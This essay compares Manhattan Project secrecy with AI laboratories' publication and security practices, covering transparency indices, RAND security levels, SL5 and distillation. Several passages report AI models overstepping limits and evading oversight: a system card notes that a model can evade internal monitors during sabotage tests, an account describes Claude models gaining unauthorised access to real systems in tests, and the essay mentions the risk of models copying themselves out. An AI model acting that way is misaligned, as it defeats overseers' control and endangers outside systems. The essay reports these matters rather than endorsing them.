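Very few Manhattan Project workers knew what they were making. Under *compartmentalisation*, managers told each person only what the job required, and only project officials and top scientists understood the whole. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* recounts that Bill Wilcox, who worked at the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, asked in his job interview what he would be doing and was told only that it was secret. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. The project could stay secret despite this turnover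 because those who left knew little about it.

Congress also knew little about the project. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this secrecy also hid cost overruns and let the project drift from its original purpose of guarding against a German bomb. A government can therefore have bureaucratic reasons to keep a programme secret even when its original motive was fear.

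Private contractors did much of the building, but the government paid for the project and was its only customer. It also tried to control the raw material. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Holloway says that American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviet Union was due to occupy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also had a uranium metal plant near Berlin bombed. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union found its own ore once it began looking seriously.

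The US government did not keep everything about the atomic bomb secret, even when belief in its power was strongest. On 12 August 1945, six days after the Hiroshima bombing, it released Smyth's account of the project. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, describes the account as general technical information, chosen to satisfy public curiosity without giving away secrets. The following year, the Atomic Energy Act put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which was given ownership of fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also created a legal category, "Restricted Data", that made most information about atomic weapons secret by default.

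### Flerov reads the silence

Soviet nuclear research largely stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Red Army, wanted to restart it. He looked through American journals, found no new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in *The New York Review of Books*. Another clue was that no American had responded when he and a colleague discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Igor Golovin, an assistant to the head of the Soviet project, who recalled that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the American project existed.

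Flerov was right, but his evidence was weaker than the story suggests. By 1942 most American physicists were doing war work, and Smyth notes that this alone soon reduced the papers reaching Breit's committee almost to zero. As an illustration with invented numbers, say the journals would stop publishing on fission with probability 0.95 if there was a bomb project, and 0.5 if physicists were merely busy with radar. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.9, which would raise a 20% suspicion to only 32%. The silence about Flerov's own discovery is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same war work could explain it.

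American physicists stopped publishing on fission in the summer of 1940, when the government had hardly started to fund research. The gap in the journals correctly showed what the physicists expected, but a reader who took it as a sign of a crash programme would have been a year and a half early.

Flerov's letter may not have changed much. The British spy John Cairncross had already passed the MAUD report to the Soviet embassy in London, and it reached Moscow in October 1941. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to such intelligence reports. Stalin ordered a uranium project in September 1942.

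### Where conduct and belief came apart

For four years Soviet leaders had good evidence that a bomb was feasible but did not act as though they expected one. They had the British report for almost a year before they did anything. The German army was close to Moscow at first, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and intelligence, suspected that the spies were feeding him disinformation. The project stayed small even after 1942. In a September 1944 letter to Beria, published by the Wilson Center, the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, described the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad and pleaded for more support. In May 1945 he and Beria asked for another 400 people. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and by 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people.

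Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists and an early start, but its project involved about 1,000 people, according to an estimate Holloway cites in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he needed to build a bomb. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious. Historians disagree about why Heisenberg asked for so little. He may have misjudged how much uranium a bomb required, or may not have been eager to find out.

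*Situational Awareness* attributes much of Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb to Fermi's silence about graphite. German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly, had no published figure to correct them, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart says more cautiously that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German project had so few people and so little money that it would probably have struggled even with the right moderator.

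The Manhattan Project also failed to keep its main secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was essentially a copy. Groves and his staff had strong reasons to stop him and large resources for doing so. A theft from an AI laboratory would therefore not show that its managers think their work unimportant. The amount they spent on preventing theft would be better evidence of how important they think it is.

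Governments also keep lesser military technology secret, so secrecy alone does not point to a superweapon. Breit's committee belonged to a larger one that reviewed papers in every field of possible military interest. The Allies also kept secret both radar and the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell as it nears its target, though nobody expected either to decide the balance of power alone. After the war, however, Congress gave atomic energy its own secrecy law and made it a state monopoly, and did nothing comparable for radar.

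### How AI differs

The United States was at peace until December 1941, so its conduct before then is a better comparison for AI today than its wartime crash programme to build the bomb. In those years, individual scientists withheld research from publication, while their government spent less on uranium research than on many ordinary weapons. The government did not start the Manhattan Project as soon as it began to worry, so a worried government today would not necessarily start a similar project immediately either.

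Spending is also harder to interpret for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. In 1944 only the government would have paid for plutonium, so the Manhattan Project's budget of $939 million that year had no commercial explanation. Companies pay for most AI development and hope to earn the money back from customers. The Manhattan Project also had a single goal that everyone in charge understood, whereas the same AI model can write software, help with homework and find military targets, so a large AI budget may reflect any of these uses.

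Withholding results is weaker evidence of alarm now than it was in 1940, because a physicist who did so gave up credit, while an AI company that does so protects a trade secret. Refusing to sell a capable model is better evidence, but the fission case offers no example of it because the Manhattan Project had no customers. Joliot may be the person from 1939 who most resembles the head of an AI laboratory. He expected an industry, competed for funds and did not trust his rivals to hold back.

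### A checklist

The table below dates six kinds of conduct from two starting points: January 1939, when physicists in the United States first took the possibility of a fission bomb seriously, and October 1941, when Roosevelt backed a large effort. For AI, each laboratory and government needs its own starting date, because they formed their expectations at different times. The last column gives the most likely innocent explanation if an AI company or a government does the same thing.

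| Conduct | Fission case | Time since January 1939 | Time since October 1941 | Other explanation in the case of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding results from publication | Voluntary review of papers, June 1940 | 1 year 5 months | 1 year 4 months earlier | Trade secrecy |
| Limiting who knows the whole plan | Policy discussions confined to six people, October 1941 | 2 years 9 months | Same month | Ordinary business confidentiality |
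| Spending heavily with no prospect of sales | Larger programme, December 1941; highest monthly spending, August 1944 | 2 years 11 months; 5 years 7 months | 2 months; 2 years 10 months | Few, if there really are no sales in prospect |
| Putting the work under state control | Roosevelt's final approval of the Army's project, December 1942 | 3 years 11 months | 1 year 2 months | Fear of misuse by criminals or terrorists |
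| Denying materials to rivals | Removal of uranium from Germany, spring 1945 | About 6 years | About 3½ years | Trade bargaining; concern about ordinary weapons |
| Making secrecy and state ownership permanent by law | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 7 years 7 months | 4 years 10 months | Few, since a merely dangerous tool would need only temporary limits |

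## Why have the laboratories stopped publishing their methods?

AI laboratories publish much less about how they build their models than they did a few years ago. Unlike the physicists' silence in 1940, this secrecy protects trade secrets, so what the laboratories choose to hide or publish is better evidence of what they expect than the secrecy itself.

### From open papers to the GPT-4 report

Until about 2022, the laboratories published much of what another company would need to build a similar model. In 2017 Google researchers described the Transformer, a design for processing text, in a paper anyone could read. OpenAI then based its GPT models on it, as Mora recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Laboratories also reported their models' size and how much text they were trained on. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*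 (2023) cites Google's Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on as few as 200 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with this practice. It described GPT-4 as a Transformer trained on public and licensed data, but gave no further details of its design, size, hardware, data, training method or *compute* (the amount of calculation used in training). OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

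The report gave many results, such as GPT-4's scores on the bar exam and dozens of other tests. OpenAI also explained that it had predicted GPT-4's error rate before training finished by fitting the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c* to much smaller models, where *L* is the error and *C* is the compute. The accompanying graph gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the prediction had worked but not how much compute GPT-4 had needed. Outsiders had to guess at such details. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models* worked backwards from published formulas and estimated that GPT-4 had about 1.1 trillion weights.

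### Tighter review at DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report, some papers had to wait six months and researchers needed several approvals. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The company replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests.

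Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the papers DeepMind held back included work in which Google's models performed worse than others. A foreign army would gain little from such a paper, but Google's investors and customers might care. The six-month wait also suits a company that wants to release a product before rivals copy the idea. The physicists who withheld papers on fission set no time limit, because they did not know how long the danger would last.

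### Measuring the decline

The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, including Chinese ones for the first time.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 | How the researchers gathered information |
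|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | They searched public sources on 10 companies |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| 2025 | 40.69 | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers compiled information on the other six; many indicators were new |

These averages do not show a steady decline, and the 2025 average is slightly above the one for 2023. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to write reports, and some of the fall in 2025 may come from the new indicators and the different set of companies. Changes in individual companies' scores are more informative, though the new indicators affect these too. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

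Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and the use and effects of their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Midjourney makes image generators, which hardly anyone considers superweapons, so its low score shows how secretive a company can be for purely commercial reasons. Wan and colleagues also found that companies selling mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, disclosed more than those selling to consumers, perhaps because business customers are more likely to ask what went into a model.

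### What a system card contains in 2026

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities, its dangers and the tests it went through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes at length how Astra responds to dangerous requests, how well it resists attempts to trick it, and how often it oversteps its instructions. OpenAI also admits that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

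The section on data and training has three short paragraphs. According to the first, OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them. The second describes how OpenAI's reasoning models learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the successful ones. The third is about test scores for older models. The section gives no figures for size, data or compute, and its description of reinforcement learning would fit almost any recent model.

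The EU's AI Act has made OpenAI disclose a little more by requiring a summary of training data in a standard format. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at "more than 10 trillion tokens". That is the highest band on the form, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 500 trillion. OpenAI names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. It also states that some training data came from its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, and from professionals it asked to create examples of office work. The form has no question about compute, and OpenAI did not disclose it.

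A competitor reading both documents would learn a lot about how Astra behaves but very little about how to build it.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Laboratories have also begun to publish results from models that outsiders cannot yet use. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It did not disclose the model's design or its cost per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least ten years. An internal version of Astra produced them, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open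 Mathematics Problems*. Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid motion. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from a different unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given that model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much compute as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt,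 whereas the Navier–Stokes work had used a large group of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of compute.

About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. The same article reports that by the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

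OpenAI published summaries of its unreleased model's reasoning for ten groups of results, but not the model's name or weights, the prompts, or the compute used for each problem. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked laboratories to disclose the model, prompts and compute (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). On 29 September the group also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use (Exame, *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada*, 2026). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims about single prompts as unverified until others can repeat the results with the model (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI accepted criticism from the people best able to judge its results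 rather than explain how it produced them.

### Trade secrecy and weapon secrecy

A company protecting a trade secret hides what rivals could copy but advertises the results, because results attract customers and investors. A government protecting a weapon also hides the results, because knowing that something works helps a rival decide where to spend its money. The French paper of 1939 had that effect in Britain and Germany, even though nearly all the work of building a bomb remained.

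| What a laboratory could hide | Trade secrecy | Weapon secrecy | What laboratories have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method, data and compute | Hides them | Hides them | OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about Astra beyond what European law required |
| Results from unreleased models | Advertises them | Hides them | OpenAI published hundreds of proofs |
| The existence of a stronger model | Often announces it | Hides it | OpenAI announced it but did not name it |
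| How dangerous a model is | Discloses it if customers, courts or regulators expect it | Hides it | OpenAI announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws |
| Papers with new ideas | Delays them until a product is ready | Withholds them for as long as the danger lasts | DeepMind delayed some by six months |

The first row is consistent with both kinds of secrecy, and the other four fit trade secrecy better. Flerov had to infer an American bomb project from the absence of published papers, but a Chinese official can read about OpenAI's best model on the company's website.

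The laboratories' secrecy does not settle what their leaders believe, because a laboratory might hide its methods whether it expected a superweapon or a commercial technology. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it would hide its training method with probability 0.95 if it expected a superweapon and 0.9 if it expected a commercial technology. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the laboratory expected a superweapon would raise that estimate to only 21% after seeing it hide the method. Suppose also that the laboratory would advertise results from an unreleased model with probability 0.2 if it expected a superweapon and 0.7 if it did not. Seeing the advertising alone would lower the observer's estimate from 20% to 7%.

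But the figure of 0.2 assumes that a laboratory expecting a superweapon would act like the Manhattan Project, which had government money and no need to impress anyone. A private laboratory has to keep raising money to build its next model, even if it expects that model to be a superweapon. If that raised the probability of advertising from 0.2 to 0.6, the observer's estimate would end up at 18%, close to where it started. The manuscripts are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI behaves like a company, but only weak evidence about what its leaders expect.

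### DeepSeek's papers

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek has published much of what American laboratories hide. Its December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the number of weights (671 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the number of chips (2,048), and explained the design in detail. A month later, its paper on a model called R1 explained how it had used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason. OpenAI had released a reasoning model months earlier without publishing its training method. DeepSeek also released the weights of both models.

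If DeepSeek had expected AI to be a superweapon and wanted China to have it first, it probably would not have published its methods. But a company that was simply protecting trade secrets would not have published them either, since they were useful to competitors. DeepSeek and OpenAI may have behaved differently because of their positions in the market. In 2024 DeepSeek was little known and had few customers to lose, and its detailed papers gave it a reputation and attracted developers to build on its models. OpenAI already had customers. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek should become more secretive as its sales grow, even if its view of AI stays the same.

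DeepSeek is also less open than its papers make it appear. Wan and colleagues placed it in the middle group of their index, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points, although all three had released the weights of their flagship models. The index also covers topics such as the sources of training data, which DeepSeek's papers hardly discuss. Even companies that give their models away tend to keep their training data secret, because competitors could use it and copyright holders could sue over it.

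### Would a laboratory hide its progress?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, expects laboratories to become much more secretive as they approach AGI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that the public typically hears about a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to lengthen this gap while using the system to automate their research and build stronger systems.

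The motives he describes differ from those behind both trade and weapon secrecy. Leaders would fear that the public would turn against them, that the government might shut them down, and that the news would make competitors race harder. News of a rival's success has already had a similar effect. OpenAI says it set its best model on the million-dollar problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

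Kokotajlo expects the White House to know about the project, because a president who had agreed to the secrecy would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. He also expects China to find out through spying, so the project would be secret mainly from the American public and Congress. He objects to the secrecy because a few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was safe, and whoever controlled the AI could use it to seize power.

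So far, the mathematics results do not fit Kokotajlo's prediction, because OpenAI announced them while the model was still internal. But his prediction concerns a system that can replace the laboratory's own researchers. Proofs are safe to advertise, and a company could publish them while hiding how much of its research AI already does.

Outsiders would struggle to see such concealment directly, but one sign would be a laboratory that had regularly announced its internal results and then stopped, while still buying more chips. Stopping would make it harder to attract investors and would not be needed to protect its methods, because a test score does not reveal how a company trained the model. Dates could later provide evidence. OpenAI gave 6 August 2026 as the latest date for Astra's training data and released the model on 3 September, which suggests that the finished version was only weeks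 old. If a future model had been in internal use for a year before anyone outside heard of it, court records or former employees might reveal this.

Kokotajlo also proposes commitments that would make concealment harder. Once a laboratory's models passed a certain score, it would have to publish its best internal results on every important test. It would also have to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models it uses internally, and publish its reasons for thinking those models safe. A laboratory might refuse to give access for ordinary reasons, because doing so would be expensive and risky. But publishing the scores would reveal no methods, so a laboratory that refused to do so would be hiding something besides trade secrets.

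## Do the laboratories guard their models like weapons?

A laboratory can keep its methods secret with little money or effort. Protecting its model weights from a foreign intelligence service would be expensive and would slow its researchers down, so strong security is potentially much better evidence of what the laboratory expects from AI. But any company would protect a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, so an observer needs to know which attackers the laboratory is trying to keep out.

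### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the five security levels usually used to judge how well laboratories protect their models. Each level is defined by the strength of the attacker it should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of the organisation |
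|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Modern software, reputable cloud providers, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Best industry practice everywhere, with outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights; a programme against insiders; two independent layers of security |
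| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Critical protections in hardware; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the strongest states treat as top priorities | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and protection equal to that of Top Secret information; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. A company that only wanted to protect a valuable product would have good reason to reach SL3, which covers industrial spies, but less reason to go on to SL4 or SL5. However, foreign intelligence services steal commercial secrets too, so a company might pay for some defence against them just to protect its sales.

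The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

### What SL5 would take

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place.

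The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, has since tried to specify them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion, using access that a state has built up over decades. To keep such an attacker out, a laboratory would do its research on a network with no outside connections. Computers that handle the weights directly would sit in enclaves, each within a single facility, and would run only tested code. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

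Much of the delay comes from hardware. Chip makers need years to design the required security features, and the facilities take years to build, so a laboratory that waits until it needs SL5 to start preparing will be too late.

People are harder to secure than buildings, and a company cannot threaten employees with prison for leaking secrets, as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues describe interviews and intensive monitoring for staff with the most sensitive access, who would also face restrictions after leaving. They call this the closest a private company can get to a government clearance, and leave open whether laboratories would also need classified contracts or new laws.

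The Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The option is meant mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research completely, when a model might be worth more inside the company than on sale. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a small lead to become decisive at that point. Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief both contributed to the draft. Their help is weak evidence of what their companies expect, since it took little more than their time, and the acknowledgements state that contributors do not necessarily endorse the document. Ordering the chips or starting construction of the buildings would be much stronger evidence.

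The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published a proposal by some of RAND's authors for a national programme to develop SL5. They put the cost of full-scale secure data centres at tens of billions of dollars and want the government to own them. They say companies would not pay for this themselves because most of the harm from a foreign state stealing or tampering with a model falls on people outside the company, and because a laboratory that slows down for security loses ground to those that do not.

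### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic ties its security to how dangerous its models are. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required ASL-3 security to protect such models against theft by non-state attackers. As it stood in October 2026, the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims for models that are "highly protected against most attackers'" attempts to steal the weights. This goal comes closest to RAND's SL3, though Anthropic says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness.

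Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made a stronger promise than the current version. It repeated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it doubted that one company could reach the highest levels of protection alone. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the whole industry should do from the company's own roadmap.

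In that roadmap Anthropic calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power. This is close to expecting a superweapon. Yet in May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff, and had put off the physical security that would go with them. Its deadline for hardening its systems more generally is July 2027, so by its own dates the AI could arrive before the defences are ready.

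Less is publicly known about security at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. IFP noted that DeepMind had committed only to SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, which would leave those models open to theft by criminal gangs and insiders. It found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have had better security than they promised, or may have improved it since, and Google has decades of experience in protecting its own infrastructure. No laboratory claims to have reached SL5.

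The scale hardly applies to Chinese companies that publish their weights, because there is no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. But the practice of publishing weights may be changing. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba released the latest version of its main model, Qwen, without the weights. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance some months earlier to discuss restricting access to their models.

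### Anthropic's hardening drive

No laboratory publishes what it spends on security, so the best available measure of effort is staff time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a drive to strengthen the company's defences, which began in early April and took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

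Assuming an engineer costs the company $1 million a year, 150 of them for three months would cost about $40 million. That is small for a frontier laboratory, but the delayed products and research probably cost more. So Anthropic gave up some speed for security, though only for a few months. Some of the changes should last longer. Fewer people and programs now have standing access to the weights, and the computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.

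Anthropic gave several reasons for the drive. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's use of autonomous AI agents had outgrown its controls, and its infrastructure was expanding quickly. Only the first reason is about theft. The company also worries that its models might break out of its systems, or that someone might use AI to break in.

This makes security harder to interpret than it was in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the defences against states overlap substantially with those against an AI that tries to copy itself or sabotage research. A laboratory that puts its models on an isolated network may be protecting them from spies or preventing them from escaping, a risk that Leslie Groves did not face with the Manhattan Project's plutonium.

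Anthropic had reason to worry. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because an outside company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic maintains that its internal security played no part. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, objected in a letter to the company that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic did not begin checking its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The lapse was in monitoring tests, not storing model weights, but it does not suggest that Anthropic was alert to patient intruders.

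### Theft and copying

RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited a Meta model that leaked in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The best-known espionage case involves code rather than model weights. In early 2024 the US Attorney General announced the arrest of a Chinese national who had allegedly stolen AI code from Google over the previous two years. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that Google caught him only because he drew attention to himself by starting companies in China.

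This short list does not show that theft is rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. The Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project came to light only years later.

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without stealing anything. In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Laboratories do this with their own models, as OpenAI did for Astra, but it is contentious when a competitor does it without permission.

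In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models through tens of thousands of accounts that concealed who was behind them, according to TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that the copiers mostly want the models' *chains of thought*, the written reasoning steps that laboratories work hard to teach through reinforcement learning. Kratsios conceded that the copies match the originals only on selected tests, though at a fraction of the cost.

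Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, warned of the same practice. The agencies blamed six Chinese companies and named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). American laboratories had complained earlier, but they would benefit from action against cheaper competitors. The three security agencies have less reason to exaggerate.

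Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the answers that the laboratory sells. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect. A laboratory can limit how much each customer may ask and block suspicious accounts, but it cannot sell a model to millions of people and still keep its answers from a determined state. All the leading American laboratories sell access anyway. This suggests that their leaders regard today's models as products and only later ones as potential superweapons, since selling access lets rivals study the models.

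### Aschenbrenner's charge

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner built his case on the gap between what the laboratories said and what they did. He wrote that they claimed to be building AGI within the decade and called American leadership decisive for national security, but measured their security against "random tech startups". Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale. He also wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with practically no background checks.

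He worried less about the weights of models that existed then than about training methods. He estimated that better methods make training roughly three times as efficient every year. American chip controls perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, so a year's worth of leaked methods could cancel their effect. He thought the methods could be kept secret, because only a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough, and he pointed out that trading firms protect strategies that a rival could learn in an hour's conversation. But he argued that the state would have to protect the weights. One security expert had told him that even after a private crash programme to secure them, China could probably steal them if that were its top priority.

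Much has improved since. Security chiefs now discuss SL5 in detail, and Anthropic has accepted some delay to strengthen its defences. Attention has also shifted towards protecting methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five further security levels for them, and notes that some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. But no laboratory has the security against state attackers that Aschenbrenner wanted, and the government project he thought necessary for it does not exist.

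He also predicted that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China. That period ended in June 2026, and the prediction is hard to check. One of the secrets he most wanted to guard was how to improve models through reinforcement learning, and seven months after his essay, DeepSeek published a method for doing so. No outsider has shown that DeepSeek had help, and if it found the method independently, better security at American laboratories would have made no difference. Either way, the advantage was short-lived, which counts against the idea that a laboratory can hold a decisive lead by keeping its methods secret.

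### Could better security sharpen the race?

Nearly everyone who writes about the subject wants laboratories to be more secure. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that goal by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from building one, and only philanthropists would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and states would have every reason to race.

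Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that having AGI alone is worth $1,000 billion to a state, that sharing it with rivals is worth $100 billion, and that building it costs $300 billion. If *s* is the probability that the secrets stay safe, the project is worthwhile when

*s* × 1,000 + (1 − *s*) × 100 > 300,

which means when *s* is above about 22%. Better security can therefore turn a project that a state would have refused into one it wants. It also affects the rival, which can no longer rely on stealing the result and must build its own or sabotage the leader's. Protection against sabotage would in turn weaken the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

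Aschenbrenner expects the opposite. If China stole a model that could automate AI research, it could speed up its own work at once, and the two countries would race a month or two apart, with no time for caution. He thinks a secure lead of a year or two would let the leader slow down when the work became dangerous. The disagreement depends partly on whether a leader with time to spare would use it for safety or to extend its lead, and on whether the country behind would give up or try harder. The Soviet Union worked harder on its own bomb after Hiroshima, although it already had the American design. The post leaves out terrorists and criminals, and concedes that anyone who worries mainly about them has a stronger case for security.

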